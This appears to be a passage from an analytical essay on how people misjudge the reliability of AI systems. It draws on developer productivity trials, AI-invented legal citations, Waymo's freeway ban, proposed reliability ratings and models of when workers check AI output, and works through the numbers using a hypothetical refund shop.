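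Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

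Holding back even one such task from an experiment can hide all the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the long task, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to report the time spent on each task. Based on its conversations with them, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects extremely well, and does not show how AI affects programmers now.

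It is less clear whether programmers still overestimate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents' estimates of the extra value they produced were lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff, most of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. This suggests that some people still overestimate the benefit, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and nobody knows the true gain for those who did.

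A newer study design does not require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same problem, making a program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the tasks best suited to AI. But the result compares two models, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI.

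A developer who times every task correctly may still misjudge how much AI helps the company, because they may never see the extra time colleagues spend reviewing their code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive but created a bottleneck in code review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often.

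### Using AI to add 27 and 56

People also misjudge AI's help on tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and summarizing a short story. Each task had an easy and a harder version. The AI was a GPT-4o chatbot on the same page.

In the first experiment, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted that they would want it for 33%. The gap was wider on the easy versions, at 38% compared with 20%.

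In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The predictions for working alone were about right, and almost all the error came from the predictions for working with AI. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. On the easy tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than those without it. Writing the prompt took more time than waiting for the reply and reading it, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions. A faster or smarter model would not remove that delay, but a more convenient way to ask for help might.

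Yu and colleagues describe this use of AI as inefficient, which is fair in terms of time. But in the second experiment, people with AI rated their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. The reduction was smaller than others had predicted, but someone who used the chatbot to avoid mental arithmetic may still have got what they wanted. People with AI also gave fewer wrong or poor answers (2.3% compared with 4.7%), and Yu and colleagues removed all such answers before comparing times.

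The third experiment tested whether experience would correct the error. Some of its 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Two tasks are very little experience, and the participants may just have stuck with the method they had used first. Yu and colleagues do not mention showing participants their times, so the result is little evidence of how people would learn if they knew how long they took.

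### Citations to cases that do not exist

Some lawyers have wrongly trusted AI output to be correct, and their mistakes are easy to document. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

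Nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, so these numbers can't be converted into error rates. The rate for the 1,492 American cases would be about 1.5% if they came from 100,000 such filings, but 0.015% if they came from ten million. Courts also miss some invented citations. Social Science Space made both points when the list had only 719 entries. The growth since then could reflect more use of AI, more careless use, or more checking by judges and opponents.

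Most of the decisions on the list involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people may have no legal training and no practical alternative to a chatbot. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that chatbots were the most common tool in these cases.

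Lawyers have fewer excuses than developers for misjudging AI's help. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that counsel's papers in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after counsel had learned of the problem. Counsel told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fake ones.

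The 90% figure may well have been accurate, and it works like a per-function rating for citing cases. At that rate, the papers had about 230 citations if the 23 fakes were the only errors. But a judge who reads the brief needs to know which 23 to ignore, and an average can't identify them. A 90% rate wouldn't be good enough for a shorter brief either. If each of 20 citations independently has a 90% chance of being real, there is only a 12% chance that all of them are.

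These failures were easier to catch than the error in the consultants' brand analysis, which took careful reading to find, because a short search shows whether a case exists. But that search doesn't show whether a brief describes the case accurately. In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyers who filed the brief admitted that they had revised it with AI without checking the citations, and they filed a correction. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

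Specialized legal research tools search a database of real documents before they answer, which should make invented cases rarer, but they still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, as an example. It also cites tests by Varun Magesh and co-authors, published in 2025, in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Unlike the count of court decisions, these rates are measured against a known total, the number of test questions. But the products have probably changed since the tests, and a law firm's own questions may be easier or harder.

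As with the consultants, it is unclear how many of these lawyers a reliability figure would have helped, because none of the cases shows what they believed.

### From one good answer to the next

People have to guess how well an AI system will handle a new request from what they have seen it do before. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected nearly 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. The changes were regular enough for a computer to predict, but they did not match the models' actual successes well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

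Inferring one ability from another makes sense with people. An employee who can apply a forty-page returns policy can almost certainly spot that a customer has asked for the same refund twice. With AI, success at the first task raises the odds of success at the second by less than one would expect. Vafa and colleagues tested models that are now old, and better models fail less often. Their remaining failures may be harder to anticipate, however, because users have seen so many successes.

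Some people trust an AI more on some tasks than on others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same AI agent for five tasks, and their average trust was 3.10 for drafting an email but 3.85 to 3.95 for three lower-stakes tasks. They also wanted much more say before the agent went ahead with the email. The paper describes this trust as "calibrated per task", but trust is calibrated only if it matches how often the agent succeeds at each task. The students may just have cared more about an embarrassing email than about a poor recommendation, which is a good reason to want to approve the email first, whatever the agent's error rate.

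The way an answer is written also affects how much people believe it. Koch (2026) reviews several experiments on this in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. In one, by Mark Steyvers and co-authors, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In another, by Jingshu Li and co-authors, people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer present.

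Daniela Fernandes and co-authors ran the experiment closest to the refund employee's problem. They gave 246 people logic problems from a law school admission test. With AI, the participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points.

### Does expertise protect people?

Experts seem to use AI more carefully. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals and found that experts more often split up the work, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied, pasted and skimmed. However, the more careful ways of working, which kept people's understanding intact, also tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

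*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study in which Yijia Shao and co-authors paired professionals with five AI agents over 386 sessions. After using the agents, less skilled workers' trust in them grew more than that of more skilled workers. Riva and colleagues suggest that trust may grow fastest where people are worst at judging whether it is warranted, and rightly call this untested.

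In the same study, workers in the top quarter for skill did better with an agent than the agent did alone in 74% of comparisons, but those in the bottom quarter did so in only 27%. People whose changes usually fail to improve the agent's work may therefore be right to trust it more. The comparison is rough because Shao and co-authors estimated skill from the same results. Still, we can't judge whether someone trusts an agent too much or too little without knowing how skilled that person is.

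A three-month field experiment by David Autor and co-authors, with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, concerns skill more than trust. An AI assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But when the lawyers later revised a document without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. This matters for anyone who plans to have junior staff check AI's work, although the experiment, as Riva and colleagues describe it, did not test whether juniors could tell a good AI draft from a bad one.

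Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment about AI's help either. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that when a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, the least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little, possibly because they sometimes accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written.

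### Too little trust

Some people lose out by ignoring good advice. In a 249-person experiment by Gaole He and co-authors, which Koch also reviews, participants who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites research in which store managers did not always follow revenue-maximizing advice from pricing software, partly because they did not trust it.

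Qi and Wang's own contribution is a mathematical model of what happens when AI improves but people misjudge it. People who underestimate the AI still benefit from each improvement, but less than they could, because they keep checking work that no longer needs it. People who overestimate it may do worse after an improvement. In the refund shop, suppose the system gets 10% of decisions wrong and an employee catches 60% of those errors, so 4% of all decisions go out wrong. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but the employee is so impressed that he stops checking, so 5% go out wrong, more than before. This can happen in the model, but Qi and Wang do not measure how often it happens in real companies.

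Underestimating a system can also save money. If a system makes errors on 5% of requests and an employee who underestimates it keeps catching 60% of them, errors get through on only 2% of requests. Whether the extra checking is worth the wages depends on the size of the refunds. If the shop loses the full amount on each uncaught error, the checking prevents a loss of about $12.90 per request (.03 × $430) for disputed orders averaging $430, but only 90 cents for $30 refunds.

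### What feedback users need

Some kinds of feedback improve how people rely on AI. In the experiment by Li and co-authors, telling participants straight away whether they had been right reduced but did not eliminate the AI's influence on their confidence. Shuai Ma and co-authors found that people with a more accurate view of their own ability relied on AI more sensibly. Moritz von Zahn and co-authors found that explanations can also help if they show where the AI's reasoning differs from the person's. Explanations that only make the answer sound better can make reliance worse.

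All this requires somebody to know the right answer, and in real work people often don't find it out. A programmer can run a test and see within seconds that a function fails. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but may wait months for a judge to reject a bad argument, and may never learn that a better one would have won. In the refund shop, customers complain when the system wrongly refuses them, but few will report being paid twice. An employee who learns only from complaints could think the system is too strict when it is actually too generous.

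It also takes longer to learn about a good system, because it fails so rarely. The system described at the start gets one in a thousand routine requests wrong and 41 in a thousand disputes. In a month with 950 routine requests and 50 disputes, an employee with perfect feedback would see about one error on routine requests and two on disputes. In about one month in eight, the employee would see no errors on disputes. This example has only two kinds of request, already labeled. In Gans's model, learning slows sharply when requests can differ in more ways.

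Supervisors may also fall into the abstention trap that Gans describes. Qi and Wang cite theoretical work by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which supervisors may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

The shop could fill some of these gaps by having an experienced employee decide a random sample of requests each week, plus extra disputes, without seeing the system's answers. The sample should include decisions that staff approved and ones they overruled. The employee who normally checks refunds should then see every disagreement, whether or not a customer complained. At two minutes each, 50 disputes a month would take less than two hours, plus the time to settle the disagreements.

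To find out whether the system saves time, the shop could randomly choose which requests staff handle by hand, as METR did with its developers' tasks. It would have to count the time spent correcting mistakes later, including the reviewing colleague's time. It would also have to choose from all the requests, because staff who are used to the system may, like METR's developers, keep the most tedious ones out of the test.

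## Ratings tied to conditions, users and versions

A machine with a good average record need not get the same authority everywhere. In November 2026, California barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The refund shop could similarly limit its system. It could also rate the system only for its own customers, try to predict which requests the system will get wrong, or check each decision before paying.

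### Waymo on streets and freeways

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. The company has an interest in this result, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

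On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on November 11 by calling the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barring its driverless cars from freeways. The order covers Waymo's permits for both regular service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

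The DMV let Waymo keep its service on ordinary streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo can also still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Its cars now have two levels of automation for the single function of driving in California, depending on the road. Waymo paused freeway rides in other states too. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

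The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because Waymo compares its cars with a human crash rate that excludes freeways. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries, and Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Even if four such incidents had each injured someone during the period studied, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 187, compared with the 1,024 expected from human drivers. The reduction would still round to 82%.

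Waymo's record is also uneven on ordinary streets. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differed. Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

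The ban may make people less safe by sending freeway passengers back to human drivers, but a comparison that leaves out freeways can't show that it does. The DMV also had evidence that an earlier repair had failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to similar incidents on May 18. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. It must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

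### Limits that someone can enforce

An automated vehicle's operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of conditions in which it may drive. A domain can specify places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo refers to its domains for driverless testing and for deployment, both of which need the DMV's approval.

The DMV's restriction applied to freeways, although the cars had failed at construction zones, which ordinary streets have too. A rule against entering construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognize them, which was the ability in doubt. A car can tell whether it is on a freeway from its position and a map. California also lets local emergency officials declare temporary no-entry zones, which driverless cars must leave or stay out of, according to Sierra Daily News. That limit also depends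 on location, so the car doesn't need to understand the emergency.

Dividing roads by location works less well when conditions change on a road the cars already use. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout because they could not cope without working traffic signals. Waymo also withdrew cars over problems with flooded roads and school buses. The streets were inside the operating domain on the map, but the cars could not handle the conditions.

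The refund shop has some limits as firm as a freeway boundary. An ordinary program can read the price of an order, the date of purchase and the number of earlier refunds before the AI system sees the customer's message. Suppose the shop lets the system pay refunds of up to $100 by itself (level 7) and requires an employee's approval above that (level 5). In the earlier example, the system gets one in a thousand routine requests wrong and 41 in a thousand disputes, for an expected loss of 91 cents per request. If every routine refund is under the limit, along with a fifth of the disputes, averaging $80 each, the expected loss from unreviewed refunds is

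.95 × .001 × $30 + .01 × .041 × $80 = about 6 cents

The shop gets this improvement without having to decide which requests are disputes, and its staff review only 4% of requests. This fix works very well for a payment system, but customers, unlike roads, can respond to it. Someone who learns about the limit can ask for two $90 refunds instead of one $180 refund, so the shop would also need a limit per customer.

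Open-ended work has few such boundaries. A law firm could let an AI system draft only contracts worth less than $10,000, but a contract's value is a poor guide to whether it contains an unusual clause. A rule limiting the system to contracts without unusual clauses has the same flaw as the rule about construction zones, because the system, or a person who has read the whole contract, must first recognize such a clause.

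### A claim about one service and its users

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. The cars now on the road may therefore differ from those that drove many of the 271.3 million miles. Zhao proposes a reliability rating that would make this limit explicit. An assessor would rate one version of a service for specified users and state how certain the rating is and when it expires.

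Zhao illustrates the proposal with a customer-support system that reads account summaries and policy documents and answers questions about bills. It can recommend passing a case to a person but can't change an account. The company wants to claim that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information and telling customers that a problem has been solved when it hasn't. Zhao divides the research needed for such a claim into six workstreams:

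| Workstream | What the assessor has to establish | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who the users are, and what counts as one task and one failure | One dispute, from the first message until the customer gets an answer, reaches a person or gives up, or the conversation hits a set limit |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of request occurs | Counts by billing problem, language and customer circumstances |
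| Judging failures | How serious each failure is, and how often the judge is mistaken | Experts review some conversations, and rules or an AI model label the rest |
| Local robustness | How results vary when users express the same request differently | Customers' own wordings, formats and attachments |
| Dependence | Which results are linked | Conversations about the same incident, or with the same customer |
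| Inference and reassessment | What the evidence supports, and for how long | An upper bound on the failure rate, a review date and a list of changes that end the claim |

In Zhao's hypothetical result, the estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The company's limit lies between these two figures. The system may well be good enough, but the company should not accept it yet because the evidence does not show that it meets the limit.

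Twelve serious failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these numbers. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,450 independent conversations to bring the bound under 2.5%. It would need more if the conversations were linked. For example, if customers affected by the same incident got such similar answers that 670 conversations provided only as much information as 335 independent ones, the estimate would stay at 1.8%, but the bound would rise to about 3.5%.

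Mistakes in judging the conversations can matter as much. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.8%, and an AI model labeling the conversations misses a fifth of the serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations. The measured failure rate would be 2.4%, and about 40% of the flagged conversations would be fine. Experts can correct for this if they check enough of the labels. Comparing two AI judges is not enough because, as Zhao points out, their agreement can't reveal a bias they share.

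Stating the rating this way would change the refund decision. Suppose one of the three errors in the shop's trial of 1,000 requests occurred among 950 routine requests and the other two among 50 disputes. At 95% confidence, the trial supports a claim that the system gets at most 0.5% of routine requests wrong. At an average of $30 per error, those errors would cost at most 15 cents per request. If an employee earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to check a refund, each check costs $1, so the shop can reasonably let the system pay routine refunds without a check.

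For disputes, the trial supports only a claim of at most 12%, or about $52 per request. The .997 looked precise because most of the evidence came from routine requests, but it gave very little information about the refunds that could cost the shop most. The shop should keep requiring an employee's approval for disputes until it has tested many more of them. Its claim about routine refunds should also name the model version, the instructions and the period of the trial, and lapse when any of them changes.

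Zhao's proposal is a research agenda that has not been validated as a whole. Methods exist for many of the separate problems, but nobody knows whether an assessment combining them would predict failures in real use. The proposal also does not yet fully cover agents. Unlike the billing system, which only gives advice, the refund system moves money, so an assessor would have to check its intermediate actions and side effects as well as its final answer. There may be too little data for some groups of users, in which case Zhao recommends saying that the evidence does not support the claim.

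A reliability claim also depends on future requests resembling past ones, but fraudsters choose their requests to exploit a system's weaknesses. If one of them finds a message that makes the system pay, that previously rare message could start arriving hundreds of times a day. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate question that needs tests by people trying to break the system.

### Predicting success request by request

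Rating each request separately would avoid averages. A second program, or the AI system itself, would estimate the chance of failure before the system acted. In 2025, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues approached this problem using general ability scales, which score how much a task demands of abilities such as reasoning or subject knowledge. Comparing those demands with a model's strengths on the same scales gives a prediction for that task, and in principle the method can be applied to kinds of task the model has never attempted.

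Users most need predictions for unfamiliar tasks, but those predictions are also the hardest to trust. A predictor can learn from a shop's past refunds that old orders often cause trouble, but this may be useless when the shop starts selling subscriptions. The warning signals that Sheng and Lu tested had a similar weakness across model updates. A shop that used ability scales would still have to compare the predictions with results on its own new products.

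When the predicted risk is too high, the system can abstain, which means giving no answer, or escalate, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. Abstaining is cheap for a research assistant because the user can open the source and read it. A customer who wants a refund still needs a decision, so the shop's system has to escalate. Abbas and colleagues argue that the decision to escalate should depend on how much harm an error would do as well as on how likely it is. If an employee who checks a refund always catches the error, the shop should escalate when

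*p* × *L* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *r* is the cost of the check. If a check costs $1, the shop should escalate a $30 refund when the chance of error is above 3.3%, and a $430 refund when it is above 0.23%. If the employee doing the check catches only 60% of errors, the thresholds rise to 5.6% and 0.39%.

In this example, good predictions would hardly change what the shop should do. The average chance of error is 0.1% for routine refunds and 4.1% for disputes, so under the rule, the shop already automates the first kind and checks the second. A predictor would have to find exceptions to be useful. Even an impressive one, which could identify 1% of routine requests that contained half of the errors, would save the shop less than $5 in a month with 950 routine requests. Checking those nine or ten requests would cost about $9.50 and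 prevent an average loss of about $14.

Finding safe disputes is worth more but is hard with confidence. To show that a group of $430 disputes has an error rate below 0.23%, the shop would need about 1,290 of them with no errors. At 50 disputes a month, that would take more than two years, even if every dispute fell in the safe group.

Predicting which outputs are wrong is more valuable when the average case is close to the break-even point, as in Gans's model. Suppose an AI system reviews contracts and gets 10% wrong, each error costs $1,000, and a lawyer charges $100 to check a contract. Checking every contract and checking none both cost an average of $100 per contract. If a predictor puts 60% of the errors into the riskiest 20% of contracts, having the lawyer check only those costs an average of $20 per contract, and the remaining errors cost $40. The total is $60, which saves the firm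 $40 per contract. A predictor no better than chance would save nothing, and most agents' confidence ratings in the Princeton airline tests were close to chance.

A system can also look safe because it hardly does anything. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request with one that completes 90% at 10 cents. If each correct answer is worth $1 and errors do no further harm, the first system returns 20 times its cost and the second returns nine times. But after costs, the first earns 19 cents per request and the second earns 80 cents. A shop should check how many requests a cautious system passes on, as well as how often it is right about the rest.

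Abbas and colleagues put a price on some kinds of error, but for severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability that applies however much money the system saves. This seems right, but someone still has to show that the system stays below the maximum, which takes a great many tests when the harm is rare.

### Checking the work instead of rating the system

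Users need to know much less about a system's reliability if they can check what it produces. The best case is a computer-checked proof, where the AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language and a small program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the AI fails 99 times and succeeds once, the checker rejects the failures, and they waste only computing time. A mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, since a valid proof of the wrong statement will also pass.

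A strategic recommendation, such as the brand advice in the BCG experiment, is very hard to check. In a real company, the result might take years to appear, and nobody would know how another brand would have done. A reviewer can read the reasoning and look up the facts, but GPT-4 made even wrong recommendations read well.

The system's reliability matters again if the check can fail. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, more than 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, 100 attempts produce one correct answer and about five wrong ones that pass, so only 17% of the accepted answers are correct. The shop would therefore still need to know which system it had, whereas a perfect checker would make either one safe to use.

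A program can check some parts of a refund but not others. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support system could draft the explanation of a refund but be unable to issue it without a separate check. A simple program could prevent duplicate payments like the one in the opening example by comparing each refund with the original card payment and refusing to return the same money again. The shop could then rule out that error without measuring how often the AI makes it. The program could also check the amount and the deadline, but it couldn't tell whether a customer was lying about a broken kettle. A person would have to judge that, although people don't always check.

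### When people choose whether to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the choice that such a person faces. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI without checking, or give it to the AI and check the result. Checking takes effort. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand, which takes more effort and may also fail. The overall chance of success on a task that the worker gives to the AI is

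*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*ᵥ

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of success, *p*ᵥ is the worker's chance by hand, and *φ* is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who catches 80% of the AI's errors reaches 86%, which is better than either alone. One who catches 20% reaches only 70%, so the employer would get better results from manual work. The break-even point is catching about 38% of the errors.

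The worker weighs effort as well as success. In the example, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Giving the task to the AI without checking its work lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort, the worker is better off with unchecked delegation than with manual work. For the employer, success is worth 26 units more than failure, and the employer bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. With these numbers, unchecked delegation always leaves the employer worse off than manual work.

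Now suppose the worker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time instead of 65%. The expected loss from delegating seems to be only 0.7 units, so half as much effort is enough to make delegation attractive. A worker who is poor at finding errors, and for whom the task takes one unit of effort, would do it by hand with an accurate belief and succeed 75% of the time. With the five-point overestimate, this worker delegates without checking and succeeds 65% of the time, a drop of ten points.

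Workers who underestimate the AI do more of the work themselves. In the model, this prevents some harmful delegation, but it also keeps workers who check well from using the AI when it would help.

The problem can occur even when the worker's beliefs are correct. If the AI really improves from 65% to 70%, the worker in this example makes the same switch, and success falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that a worker who gets better at checking can also produce worse results for the employer. The improvement may lead the worker to choose checked delegation even though manual work would still give better results. In the basic model, a worker delegates either every task or none, so a slight change in the AI or in the worker's skill can cause a sudden switch. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as workers delegate more, the switch becomes gradual but the harmful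 cases remain.

In the model, a worker never rejects a correct answer from the AI and is never influenced by a wrong one when redoing the task. Real reviewers make both mistakes, so checking may help less than the equation implies.

Huang and colleagues also show how an employer could estimate the model's quantities from records of actual work. They use data on clinicians who read chest X-rays alone and with AI, and work through one clinician's results. On 38 cases, this clinician fully matched the experts' labels 17 times alone and 15 times with AI, while the AI alone did so 14 times. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. The equation then implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of one or two cases could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

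For the refund shop, the model suggests a risk at level 5, where the approving employee decides how carefully to read each case. If the shop expects 60 approvals an hour, the employee has one minute for a check that should take two. Huang and colleagues find that tight time limits can push workers into unchecked delegation because they no longer have time to work carefully.

They also consider paying workers for checking that the employer can observe. In the model, a modest reward leads more workers to check and reduces the cases in which AI makes results worse. The shop could ask employees to mark the message or policy clause that justified each disputed refund, and give them time to do so. An employee could still mark a clause without thinking, so the shop should judge the arrangement by how many known errors its staff catch. For routine refunds, the average loss from the system's errors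 is about 3 cents and a check costs $1, so the shop would do better to rely on the automatic checks and free its employees for the disputes.
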